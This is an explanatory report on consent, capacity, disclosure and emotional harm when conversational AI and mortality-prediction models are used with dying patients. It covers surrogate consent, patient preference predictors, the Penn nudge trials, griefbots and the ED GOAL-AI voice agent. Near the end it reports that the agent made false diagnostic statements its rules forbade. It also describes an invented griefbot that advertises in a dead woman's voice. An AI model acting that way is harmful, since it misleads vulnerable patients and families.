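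Relatives' decisions can differ from patients' in either direction. In a flu vaccine trial in care homes, 75% of relatives and friends (82 of 109) advised enrolment, but only 38% of residents with capacity (155 of 411) agreed to take part. In a trial of pressure-relieving mattresses, relatives turned down 45% of the invitations they received, while 82% of eligible patients with capacity joined. The people who lacked capacity may have differed from the others in ways that justified some of the gap, but both results add to the case for asking patients early.

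### English and American rules

If Arthur had a daughter who thought he would enjoy talking to the agent, in Leeds she would advise the researcher, while in Seattle she would consent for him if state law gave her the authority.

According to the official notes to the English *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the consultee must be someone close to the patient who is not acting professionally or for payment. If there is no such person, as in Arthur's real situation, the researcher nominates someone independent of the research. If the consultee advises that the patient would probably have refused, the researcher must leave him out of the study. The research must also relate to the condition that impairs his capacity, or to its treatment, and the team must be unable to do it as effectively with only people who can consent. If he appears to object, the researcher must generally stop.

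The US federal rule for research requires consent from the participant or from a "legally authorized representative". State law determines who that is, and where it doesn't specify anyone, researchers follow the institution's policy on who may consent to ordinary treatment. The federal rule has special sections for children and prisoners but none for adults who lack capacity, and leaves ethics boards to add safeguards for them. American researchers therefore have clearer rules on who can sign for a patient, but fewer fixed limits on what the study may involve.

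English rules also depend on what researchers are testing. The Health Research Authority says the Act covers research that would normally need consent, except clinical trials of medicines, which have separate regulations. A participant's earlier consent can still count after he loses capacity in a drug trial, but it is not enough by itself in a study of a conversational agent. The notes on *Section 30* describe a special arrangement for participants who lose capacity partway through, but only for projects that began before the Act's research rules took effect. A team starting a study of a conversational agent now should therefore get approval to cover loss of capacity before any participant loses it.

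### The MORECare_Capacity statement

The most detailed guidance on these problems is the MORECare_Capacity statement, which Evans and colleagues published in 2020. They first reviewed 89 studies of consent and impaired capacity, 16 of them in palliative care or cancer, and then held a workshop in London. Of the 83 people they invited, 39 came, and a third of those were patients, carers or charity representatives. The group proposed 184 recommendations, which the researchers merged and cut to 29.

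In an anonymous online survey, 43 people rated each recommendation from one to nine, and 36 of them rated the revised versions in a second round. They agreed on 24 recommendations. At a final meeting, 19 experts debated the points that were still uncertain, including how to support consultees and train staff. The finished statement contains 20 solutions.

Several of the statement's recommendations apply directly to conversational agents. When people are likely to lose capacity, researchers should ask them in advance to choose a consultee. Researchers should also plan more than one route to consent in the same study. They should confirm at each point of data collection that a forgetful participant still wants to take part, and watch for signs that someone wants to withdraw, such as agitation or a remark like "I'm unsure why you are asking me".

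An agent that talks to patients every day also collects data from them every day, but repeating the full consent procedure each time would exhaust most of them. A sensible alternative is for the agent to ask a one-sentence question each day ("Would you like to talk today?") and for a person to check consent properly each week, or sooner if the patient's medication or health changes.

The statement is a consensus, and nobody has tested its 20 solutions as a package. Researchers and clinicians dominated the workshop, and they had reasons to want recruitment to succeed. The literature search ended in October 2018, so the statement doesn't consider software that talks to participants between visits. Its central advice, to involve patients and families early, has better support because in the trials that struggled most, researchers often had nobody left to ask. In the mattress trial, researchers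 could not find an available relative for 2,286 of 2,445 patients who lacked capacity.

### A six-month study of a daily conversational agent

A hypothetical study illustrates the scale of the problem. It enrols 1,000 terminally ill people, all with capacity, to talk to a conversational agent every day for six months. Each month, 10% of those still able to consent die and another 10% lose capacity. For simplicity, nobody regains it.

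| End of month | Still able to consent | Died with capacity, total | Lost capacity, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 640 | 180 | 180 |
| 3 | 512 | 244 | 244 |
| 4 | 410 | 295 | 295 |
| 5 | 328 | 336 | 336 |
| 6 | 262 | 369 | 369 |

After six months, about 26% can still consent (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.262). If the researchers analysed only these people, they would judge the agent by the patients whose illness advanced most slowly. The agent is also most likely to confuse the 369 people who lost capacity, some of whom will have died since.

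The table also shows why the frequency of checks matters. If a researcher assessed capacity once a month, each of these 369 people would keep talking to the agent for about 15 days, on average, before anyone noticed. Ignoring deaths in between, that is about 5,500 days of conversation without valid consent. Weekly checks would cut the total to about 1,300 days. The agent could reduce it further by raising an alarm when a user seems confused, such as when she no longer knows where she is or her answers stop fitting the questions.

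The agent should not decide whether she has capacity. It should have a low threshold for fetching someone who can, and the team should agree on the procedure with the ethics committee in advance:

1. The agent stops the study questions. It tells the user in a short sentence that it is a computer program and is getting someone to help. It doesn't quiz her or argue with her about what is real.
2. It immediately alerts a named person on duty, because new confusion can be the first sign of a treatable infection or a problem with medication. If the user is at home and nobody can reach her, that person contacts someone nearby or the emergency services.
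3. Data collection stops automatically. The software marks the conversation from the first sign of confusion and keeps it out of the analysis, though clinicians can see whatever they need to keep her safe.
4. A trained person assesses her capacity the same day and, if the cause may pass, again later.
5. If her capacity returns, a researcher asks whether she wants to continue and whether the team may use the marked conversation. If it doesn't, the team follows her advance wishes and consults the person she chose or asks her surrogate, as the local rules require. Without approval to include people who lack capacity, the team withdraws her.

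At enrolment, each participant should say who may receive which information about them. A husband may need a call saying that his wife is confused, but that doesn't entitle him to six weeks of transcripts. Participants should also decide what happens to the data they have already given if they lose capacity.

The team should be able to switch off data collection without switching off the agent. A confused user may find the voice comforting, and the staff may decide to leave it on for a while, with someone present and no recording. But the voice may distress her if she thinks it belongs to her dead sister, and the staff may then decide to switch it off.

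The agent should take particular care with anything a patient says about treatment while confused. If she says she wants no more antibiotics, the agent should tell her clinicians and warn them that she was confused when she said it. It must not record the statement as her settled wish.

### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

The hardest case is when a patient can't communicate, a treatment decision is urgent, and software could be used to predict what she would have chosen. Proposals to use such software mostly concern treatment, such as resuscitation after the heart stops, not consent to research.

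Surrogates usually either try to make the decision the patient would have made (substituted judgment) or choose what would be best for her overall (the best-interests standard). An advance directive, which records a person's treatment wishes ahead of time, would help with both. But according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write one, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises.

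Human surrogates are less accurate than most families would expect. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about extending these tools to children, cites a systematic review in which surrogates predicted patients' preferences wrongly about a third of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if the question has two possible answers, since random guesses would be wrong half the time.

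According to research summarised in *I Wish I Knew*, earlier conversations between patients and surrogates may make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, without making them much more accurate. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on a study of patients with dementia, which found that surrogates' own values also affect their recommendations. A speaker on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care, said that some data suggest a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress after making such decisions.

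In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model, which would not need generative AI, would then compare an incapacitated patient with similar respondents and estimate the patient's most likely preference.

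Eleven years later, a Swiss and German team published a working version. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with up to 70.6% accuracy.

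The comparison is fair because the models and the partners were tested on the same question about the same people. Still, almost three in ten predictions were wrong. The participants also came from the general older population and were answering a hypothetical question, and dying patients may feel differently. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. If 65% of a group want resuscitation, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals.

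Critics of Rid and Wendler's idea objected that predicting a woman's wishes from her age and religion fails to respect her as an individual, even if the prediction is right. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. It would further train (fine-tune) a language model on the patient's own emails, health records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to objections to the P4. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors, so the people who proposed both tools are defending them. They acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

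Earp and colleagues argue for predicting patients' wishes because the current alternative is weak. Decades of campaigns have not persuaded most people to write advance directives, and some patients have no surrogate. A prediction could give an isolated patient's doctors at least some evidence of her wishes, and it could relieve a son of the feeling that he alone decided whether his father lived. Earp and colleagues want the tool to supplement human judgment, with people remaining responsible for the decision.

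The indirect evidence that a language model could do this is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 samples of patients' answers and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

Earp and colleagues put more weight on a study in which AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and then imitated them. The imitations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates, but the study's figure is relative to how consistently people answer. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, the imitation gets 68% right, which is roughly as accurate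 as human surrogates already are.

One objection to the P4 is that a language model may default to the most common view in its original training data when it has too little information about the patient. This might bias its predictions for everyone, either towards prolonging life or away from it. Average accuracy can hide such a bias, so developers should report separately how often the model wrongly predicts that a patient wants treatment and how often it wrongly predicts that she doesn't. The distinction matters because doctors can sometimes stop an unwanted treatment later, but they can't reverse a death that followed a wrong prediction of refusal.

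Training data can also make the effects of past unfairness look like patients' preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders can't easily distinguish a woman who has no order because she wants resuscitation from one who didn't sign because she feared doctors would then neglect her.

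Nobody can check most predictions of what a patient would want, because the patient can't be asked and may die. Even a patient who recovers may have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues accept the problem but point out that it affects human surrogates just as much. They propose testing every method on people who can still state their preferences, including some who are about to lose capacity. That is probably the best available test, though agreement with a healthy person's answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than it looks.

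*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's digital records contain good evidence of her wishes, people can use it without a prediction, and if they don't, the model has nothing reliable to go on. But using the evidence directly is harder than the paper assumes, because someone may have to search thirty years of emails in an hour. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that points to a message from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. A tool that finds this message and shows it to the family is useful even if its prediction is poor, because they can judge the message for themselves. The tool must show the original, since a language model can invent a convincing email.

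A score from the software could also end the discussion. Relatives who disagree with it may feel they have to prove it wrong, and tired doctors may find it easier to cite the score than to hear them out. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. They add that families could decline to see the prediction, but this is a weak safeguard if the doctor has already seen it.

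Harborview Medical Center in Seattle appears to have come closest to using such a tool in a hospital. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a resident fellow at UW Medicine (not the Ahmad who led the English hospice interviews), works with its trauma department. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes him as taking the first steps towards piloting AI surrogates there. Experts told the outlet that no hospital had yet deployed one.

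A trauma unit is a more natural place for this research than a hospice. A motorcyclist who arrives unconscious had no reason to discuss resuscitation beforehand, and his family may be hours away. Doctors can usually foresee a terminally ill patient's loss of capacity, so they have time to ask her what she wants. A predictor could still be useful for drafting an advance directive that she corrects while she is able to, a suggestion Earp and colleagues mention. If the draft includes a refusal of ventilation but she says she would accept a ventilator until her grandson's wedding, her clinicians should record her answer and discard the prediction.

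## What patients must be told, and what they can consent to

Even a patient with capacity can't give valid consent unless someone has explained what she is agreeing to. Disclosure means giving people the information they would reasonably want before they decide. A patient can see who is listening when a human interviewer sits by the bed, but with an AI she can't see who will read the conversation or whether anyone would come if she asked it for help.

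Even when patients never talk to an AI, a hospital may, without telling them, run a model over their records to estimate how soon they will die.

### Before the first conversation

Arthur, the hospice patient whom researchers have invited to talk to a voice agent, needs to know six things before he decides.

| What he needs to know | What a researcher could say |
|---|---|
| It is not a person | "The voice is a computer program. It can sound kind, but nobody is there." |
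| What it can't do | "It can't examine you, change your medicine or tell you how long you have. It sometimes gets things wrong." |
| Who reads the conversation, and how soon | "Nobody listens while you talk. A researcher reads it that evening. Your nurses see only what you agree to share, unless you seem to be in danger." |
| What happens in an emergency | "If you are in pain or frightened, press your call bell. The program tries to alert a nurse, but it can miss things." |
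| What happens to the data after his death | "We keep the recordings for five years, even if you die before then. You can tell us now who may hear them." |
| That refusing costs him nothing | "Your care will be the same if you say no, and you can stop whenever you like." |

A researcher can read the right-hand column aloud in about a minute, which suits a patient who tires quickly. The ethics committee may also require a longer form, but these points should come first.

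The line about who reads the conversation needs the most care. "Your care team can see your conversations" may be true even if no nurse opens the system before Monday. But a man who tells the agent on Friday night that he can't bear the pain will reasonably think he has told the nurses. The researcher should therefore tell patients when staff read the transcripts, including whether anyone reads them at weekends.

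Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, recommends that hospitals tell patients when an AI tool is in use, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is. She would also have hospitals explain why they believe the tool improves care, how they monitor its performance and what choices patients have. This advice suits a tool that a hospital has already adopted. In a study, nobody knows yet whether the agent helps, and a researcher who explained why it improves care would encourage participants to assume that it does, a mistake they already make easily.

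### Mistaking a study for care

Therapeutic misconception is the mistaken belief that a research procedure is treatment designed for one's own benefit. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named it in 1982. A patient in a drug trial has it if she thinks her doctor chose her dose to suit her, when a computer assigned it at random. A patient who knows her dose was random but still hopes it will work does not have this misconception, and her consent is sound.

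The mistake is easier to make with a conversational agent, because a conversation resembles care much more closely than a random dose does. Arthur's agent might ask every morning how he slept and whether the pain is any better. A nurse would ask the same questions and act on the answers. If the researchers only want to learn whether patients will discuss symptoms with software, his answers may not affect his morphine. But Arthur may not tell the nurse about his pain because he feels he has already reported it.

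An agent's friendly manner makes this misconception worse. When it says "I'm here for you", a patient may take it as a promise of care for as long as he needs it, although the software will stop when the study ends. Telling him that the agent isn't a person doesn't correct the misconception, because he can know he is talking to a program and still believe that the program is part of his treatment.

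Researchers can check for this misunderstanding by asking questions that a patient can answer only if he understands the difference, such as "If you tell the voice that your pain is worse, who will find out, and when?" and "What happens to the voice when the study ends?" If Arthur says that a nurse will come, the researcher should explain again. The agent can also repeat the point if he mentions pain, by saying that it hasn't told anyone and offering to alert the nurse.

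A better remedy is to have the software send every report of a symptom to the nurses, which makes the belief partly true. Patients who misunderstand the study then lose much less. They may still think that someone chose the questions for their benefit, so the explanation is still necessary.

### How studies describe consent to AI

Published studies offer little guidance on how to word a consent request, since the 15 that Peerawong and colleagues reviewed rarely described consent to the AI itself. One of the 15 used smartwatch data to predict which of 40 people with terminal cancer would die within seven days. A patient might gladly wear a watch to count his steps but object to its being used to predict whether he will die that week.

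Peerawong and colleagues recommend tiered consent, in which patients agree to each use separately, unless an ethics committee has validly waived consent. Arthur could agree to talk to the agent and let researchers read the transcripts, but refuse to let a company train its software on them. Peerawong and colleagues also want patients to have the option of human-only care. But in a hospice with no spare staff, a patient who turns down the agent may get no conversation at all, and the researcher should tell her so.

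The consent required can also vary with the tool. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose three levels (disclosure, assent and consent), which become more demanding as the clinical risk and the patient's need for a say increase. They interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine American hospital sites. On a five-point scale, council members strongly supported informing all patients about AI in their care (4.48 on average) but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). They wanted to hear about AI well before a stressful or urgent moment, which suggests telling dying patients at or before admission to the hospice. The council members were mostly white and highly educated, and the study did not set out to recruit dying people.

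### What seriously ill people say about chatbots

*What Does a Chatbot Know About Life?* (2026) reports a survey of 203 American adults about using chatbots for advance care planning. Of these, 75 said they had a life-limiting illness. Across all respondents, 73.9% preferred to have the conversation in person with a medical professional, and 7.4% preferred a chatbot. Because the question compared an in-person professional with an online chatbot, some respondents may have objected to having the conversation online rather than to using a chatbot.

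Respondents were open to using chatbots for information and practical tasks, but much less so for emotional support. They felt more comfortable if the chatbot said immediately that it was a chatbot, or if their doctor promised to follow up face to face. A chatbot that implied it was a real person made them very uncomfortable. They also preferred typing to speaking, but many patients near death are too weak to type.

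One respondent, who relied on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, wanted to talk to a professional but doubted that any would have time. People in this position might agree to use a chatbot because they expect nothing better. Their consent can still be valid, but researchers shouldn't count it as evidence that they like chatbots.

The survey is weaker evidence about people in their last weeks. It ran online, nearly half the respondents had a graduate degree, and "life-limiting" covered conditions that people live with for years. Respondents also had to imagine the chatbot they were judging. The ill and healthy groups gave similar answers about which tasks a chatbot could do accurately, and differed clearly on only one of the 11, finding the right specialist.

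*A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists* (Rhee, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people about AI in palliative care. Six were patients, four were care partners (people who help care for a patient), and 12 were clinicians, bioethicists or both. Interviewees valued the doctor-patient relationship more than the AI's performance. They agreed that AI tools need oversight and wanted patients to be taught about new ones. The study included only ten patients and care partners, all from one hospital clinic, so it is better evidence of what people worry about than of how common those worries are.

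Rhee and colleagues recommend using patients' data only for clinical care. This would prevent companies from keeping conversations to improve their products, which is a common commercial practice. Read strictly, it would also rule out research. A sensible compromise is to use data for clinical care by default and ask patients separately about any other use.

### The Penn Medicine trials

Patients can't ask questions about an AI if they don't know that their hospital uses one. The best-studied example is a model that Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, used to estimate which patients might die within 180 days. The large cancer trial in Peerawong and colleagues' review used the same model.

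*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes software that used electronic health records every Thursday to estimate the risk of death for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician received an email linking to a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, excluding anyone below 10%. The list described them as patients "who may benefit from" a serious illness conversation. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a reminder by text message, unless they had opted out for that patient. The emails also showed clinicians how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues.

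The researchers tested the reminders in a stepped trial, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. They sorted nine cancer clinics into eight groups. No group received the new reminders for the first four weeks. Two more groups then started every four weeks, and all had them by week 17. This let the researchers compare clinics with and without reminders at the same time, and each clinic with its own earlier record.

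*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks, covering 41,021 appointments.

| Outcome | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illness conversation, all appointments | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Serious illness conversation, appointments with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
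| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Hospice enrolment before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Conversations with high-risk patients became about four times as common, though most appointments still passed without one. The fall in chemotherapy is less certain. The three-quarters drop in the odds appears only after adjustment for clinic and time period, while the raw figures show a fall of about 30%, and the comparison group included just 24 patients who received such treatment. Intensive care and hospice use did not change significantly. The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, so it can't show whether they were glad of the conversations.

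The university's review board waived informed consent for the clinicians and all 20,506 patients, saying that the study evaluated a health system initiative and posed minimal risk. Robbins (2020) reported that clinicians at Penn and at Stanford, which was introducing a similar tool, almost never told patients that an AI had helped prompt the conversation.

The waiver has a reasonable defence. Professional guidelines already recommended serious illness conversations, the clinicians had training in them, and any clinician could ignore a reminder. Asking for consent would have meant telling thousands of people, many with curable cancer, that software was about to estimate their risk of death. Those who agreed would probably have differed from those who refused, and the results would have applied to fewer patients.

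But a reminder that is harmless in itself can still have serious effects. The researchers wanted to change what doctors said to people about dying, and hoped to change treatment too. The software also scored patients in clinics that had not yet started, without passing the lists to their doctors. This gave the researchers a fair comparison, but it meant the health system held warnings about some patients that nobody acted on.

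Minimal risk alone is also not enough for a waiver of consent under the general US federal rule. The research must be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and participants should receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. A hospital can still tell patients about a trial when consent is waived, for example with a notice in the waiting room or a letter when the trial ends.

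Some researchers ask doctors, but not patients, for consent. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, an Indiana University pilot, hospital doctors gave verbal consent before they saw a model's estimates of their patients' risk of death. The review board treated the pilot as quality improvement and waived the informed-consent requirement.

A later Penn trial contacted patients directly. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) studied 4,450 patients whose estimated risk of death within 180 days was at least 10%. They randomly assigned about half to receive a text message and email with a three-item questionnaire meant to prepare them for a serious illness conversation. Combined with extra feedback to clinicians, the messages raised the share of patients with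 a recorded conversation from 11.2% to 14.1%, but on their own they made no clear difference. The board again waived consent. The protocol, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* (Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues, 2021), did include a plan to seek consent for follow-up interviews. Patients could therefore decline an interview, and they could opt out of further texts, but they had no chance to refuse the prediction that led to the messages.

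By then the basic reminders had become routine care at Penn, so research rules no longer applied to them. In *An invisible hand*, an investigation for the health news outlet STAT, Robbins and Brodwin (2020) found that many American hospitals classed such tools as part of hospital operations and did not tell patients about them. Some also gave this classification as their reason for not publishing how well the tools worked. At Parkland Hospital in Dallas, however, the orthopaedics department explained a model that predicted death within 48 hours and asked patients to consent to its use.

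### Telling a patient about a prediction of death

The argument for telling patients about the use of AI starts from informed consent law, which requires clinicians to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites surveys in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to know about AI in their care, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on it. A 2025 Italian law requires clinicians to inform patients whenever they use AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

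Dying people also have practical reasons to want an estimate. A 63-year-old hospice patient quoted in *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* wanted to know whether he had weeks or months, but said "nobody dare tell me". He could have used an honest answer to decide whom to see and what to finish. A patient who knows about a prediction can also challenge it. She might know, for example, that her record is out of date. In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, a study of people with an aggressive brain cancer, eight of 13 patients worried that a model would make mistakes.

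Researchers quoted in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* said that the Penn reminders also reduced spending near the end of life. The savings may come entirely from avoiding treatment that patients didn't want, but a patient could still reasonably want to know that the program that prompted a talk about her goals tends to save money.

The argument against disclosure is that it can hurt people and give them little they can use. Wang, a Stanford doctor whom Robbins interviewed, said it would be "very, very devastating" to hear that a computer had predicted death within a year. A 92-year-old woman in the PiPS2 study would "rather not know" when she was going to die, because an exact date would make her more anxious. STAT asked four seriously ill or formerly ill patients about AI advice to their doctors, and three said they wouldn't want to be told about it. A patient in *Patients’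 and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared a doctor's use of AI to a plumber's choice of tools.

The predictions are also easy to misread. In the Penn trial, only 35.2% of high-risk patients died by the end of follow-up, and someone with a 10% risk got the same label as someone with a 60% risk. Of the 1,417 patients who died, 622 were not in the high-risk group. Telling patients whether the model flagged them could therefore terrify some who will live for years and falsely reassure others who have only months left. Stanford's designers hid the probability from their own clinicians because they thought it was too easy to misinterpret.

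Most of these objections apply to telling a patient her own result, not to telling every patient that the hospital uses such a model, because a general notice reveals nobody's prognosis. The framework by Mello and colleagues, as summarised in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, supports this distinction. Hospitals would decide what to disclose at the bedside by weighing the tool's risk of physical harm and whether the patient could act on the information, but would be open about their use of AI in any case. Its focus on physical harm is too narrow for predictions of death, because the most likely harms are fear, lost hope and a damaged relationship with the doctor.

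A general notice also doesn't justify using a poor model, because a frightened patient can't evaluate the software. The bioethicists Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London say that consent can't substitute for rigorous standards of safety, effectiveness and fairness.

A patient may ask, "Why are you bringing this up today?" If a text message prompted the doctor that morning, "It just seemed like a good time" is misleading. An honest answer could be, "A program that checks patients' records suggested it, and when I looked at yours, I agreed." A doctor who can't truthfully say they looked at the record and agreed should reconsider whether to have the conversation that day.

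The best course is to ask patients what they want to know before giving them a computer's estimate of when they will die. Only eight of the 2,267 patients assigned to receive the Penn questionnaire reported concerns, which is good evidence that asking does little harm. The questionnaire is weaker evidence about what patients want, because nearly half never replied. Of the 1,166 who did, 88.3% wanted "all the details" from their care team, but they make up only 45% of everyone assigned to receive the questionnaire, and they may have been thinking of scan results rather than a computer's estimate of when they would die.

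Other studies also support asking patients what they want to know. Patients in *Head and neck cancer patients’ preferences for individualized prognostic information* wanted doctors to find out what each person was ready to hear, and sometimes to say nothing about prognosis. The trainee doctors in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* thought patients must be the ones to choose whether to know how much time they had left.

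A clinic should ask everyone with a serious diagnosis, at an early visit, how much they want to know about their prognosis. If it asks only the patients its model has flagged, they can infer from the question that their prognosis is poor. The clinic should offer real options. A patient might want numbers, only a general idea ("months, not years"), or nothing, or she might want the doctor to tell her son instead. The doctor should record the answer and check it again after any major change, since patients who first wanted no numbers may need them later.

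A patient who asks for the estimate should hear what it means. With the Penn figures, a doctor could say, "Among 100 people the program put in this group, about 35 died over the following months and 65 were still alive. I know things about you that aren't in the program's data, so let me tell you what I think." A patient who doesn't want an estimate can still talk about what matters to her. But if another round of chemotherapy is unlikely to help, she needs to know that to make a sound decision about it.

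### Consent that outlasts the patient

A patient can change her mind about her data only while she is alive and has capacity. Researchers who rely on process consent can't renew it after she dies, but they still have her recordings. She therefore has to decide in advance how long they may keep them, who may listen and whether anyone may use them for another purpose. Peerawong and colleagues recommend time limits on access and rules for deletion, so that nobody can feed a dead participant's words into other AI systems without permission.

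Voice recordings need a separate consent question, because agreeing to a study of how patients talk about dying does not mean agreeing to have one's voice copied. Current software can imitate a voice from a short sample, and a few weeks of Arthur's conversations would be more than enough.

Some people want an AI copy of themselves. In 2024 Michael Bommer, a German man with terminal colon cancer, worked with the company Eternos to build one for his wife, Anett. He recorded phrases and supplied stories and opinions from his life, which the software used to answer new questions in his voice. His consent was about as clear as consent to a digital copy can be, because he helped make it and knew whom it was for.

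Other cases are harder because the people involved can want different things. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) distinguish three roles: the data donor, whose data the copy imitates; the data recipient, who holds the data after the donor's death; and the service interactant, who talks to the copy. A widow may be both recipient and interactant, but a son could hold his father's messages and let a cousin talk to a copy the father never wanted.

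One of their invented cases shows what a donor stands to lose. A woman uploads her dead grandmother's messages and voice notes to an app and enjoys talking to the copy, until it starts recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. A dying person is alive when she hands over her data, and she has an interest in being able to rely on what people promise her, just as she does when she writes a will. That is true even though philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be harmed.

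Before anyone builds a copy, the donor should therefore settle several points:

- which messages, recordings and photographs the company may use, and which stay private
- who may talk to the copy, and whether the holder of the data may add other people
- whether it may compose new sentences or only replay recorded ones
- whether anyone may use it for advertising, or to train other software
- when it ends, who can switch it off sooner, and what happens if the company closes or another company buys it

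No donor can approve every sentence a copy will produce, which is a good reason to let cautious people choose replay only. But donors can test a copy while they are alive. Someone in Bommer's position can ask it about his marriage or his politics, correct its mistakes, and have the company delete it if he dislikes the result. A company that delivers the copy only after the donor dies removes this safeguard.

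The donor should also say whether relatives may consult the copy about his medical care if he loses capacity before he dies. A program he built to tell family stories gives no special insight into whether he would accept a ventilator, but it would answer in his voice, and his family might find that very hard to ignore. Unless he has agreed to this use and recorded his wishes about treatment, his family should leave the copy switched off while they decide.

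Finally, someone independent of the family and the company should ask the patient in private whether he wants an AI copy made. A dying father may find it hard to refuse a daughter who is begging him to leave one. He may also not want to spend his remaining time recording phrases for it. If he dies without answering, nobody should treat that as consent.

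## Emotional harm when an AI talks about dying

A patient can understand a study, agree to it freely and still be hurt by what the agent says. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to distinguish between tears, burden, lasting harm and boundary violations, which are easy to confuse at the bedside.

A woman who cries while talking about a grandson she won't see grow up may be having the conversation she most wanted to have. Burden is the strain a patient feels during a session, such as tiredness or discomfort with a subject he would rather have avoided. It ends with the session, and he may think the session was worth it. Lasting harm continues afterwards. For example, he may lie awake for several nights or stop talking to the nurses he used to joke with. A boundary violation occurs when the agent does something its designers have forbidden, such as giving a diagnosis.

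A boundary violation is a fault in what the software says, whether or not the patient suffers tears, burden or lasting harm, and it may not upset anyone at the time. If the software tells a woman in a pleasant voice that her cancer has reached her liver, she may believe it and phone her sister, and a study that counts only visible distress will miss the violation.

Most dying people who agree to discuss death with a human interviewer report little stress, so the open question is what an AI adds to the risk. (Harm from depending on an agent builds up over weeks and calls for different safeguards.)

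### The ED GOAL-AI study

The best direct evidence comes from ED GOAL-AI, the voice agent for emergency patients. Rahman and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download, on 500 synthetic conversations. They generated these from transcripts of real serious illness conversations, and clinical researchers checked them. The examples trained the model to ask questions in a sensible order, acknowledge answers and respond kindly when a patient showed distress. The team ran everything on local equipment because what patients say about the end of their lives is sensitive health information.

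One program detects when the patient is speaking, and another turns the speech into text. The language model uses this text and the conversation so far to write a reply, which a speech program reads aloud. The team slowed the voice by 10% and made the software wait longer during pauses, to suit older people. The model never receives the sound of the patient's voice, so it gets the same text whether the patient says a sentence cheerfully or through tears.

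After asking about a good day, the agent asks what the patient understands about their medical problems, what matters most to them in future care, and whether they have told the people closest to them what care they would accept if they got sicker. It then asks what would matter if time became short. If an answer is brief or unclear, it can ask up to two follow-up questions. Under its instructions, it must not say anything about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and must refer medical questions to clinicians. This rule is hard to keep because the question about medical problems invites patients to discuss subjects the agent may not comment on.

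The 55 patients were 74 years old on average, and nine in ten were white. Only 20 qualified because of a serious illness. The staff member at each bedside gave technical help but did not steer the conversation.

Six patients did not finish their conversations. One asked to stop, and medical care interrupted another. The other four conversations ended because of technical failures. The agent kept repeating a question in two of them, the audio failed in another, and in the remaining one the agent made the false diagnostic statements, which AI researchers call hallucinations.

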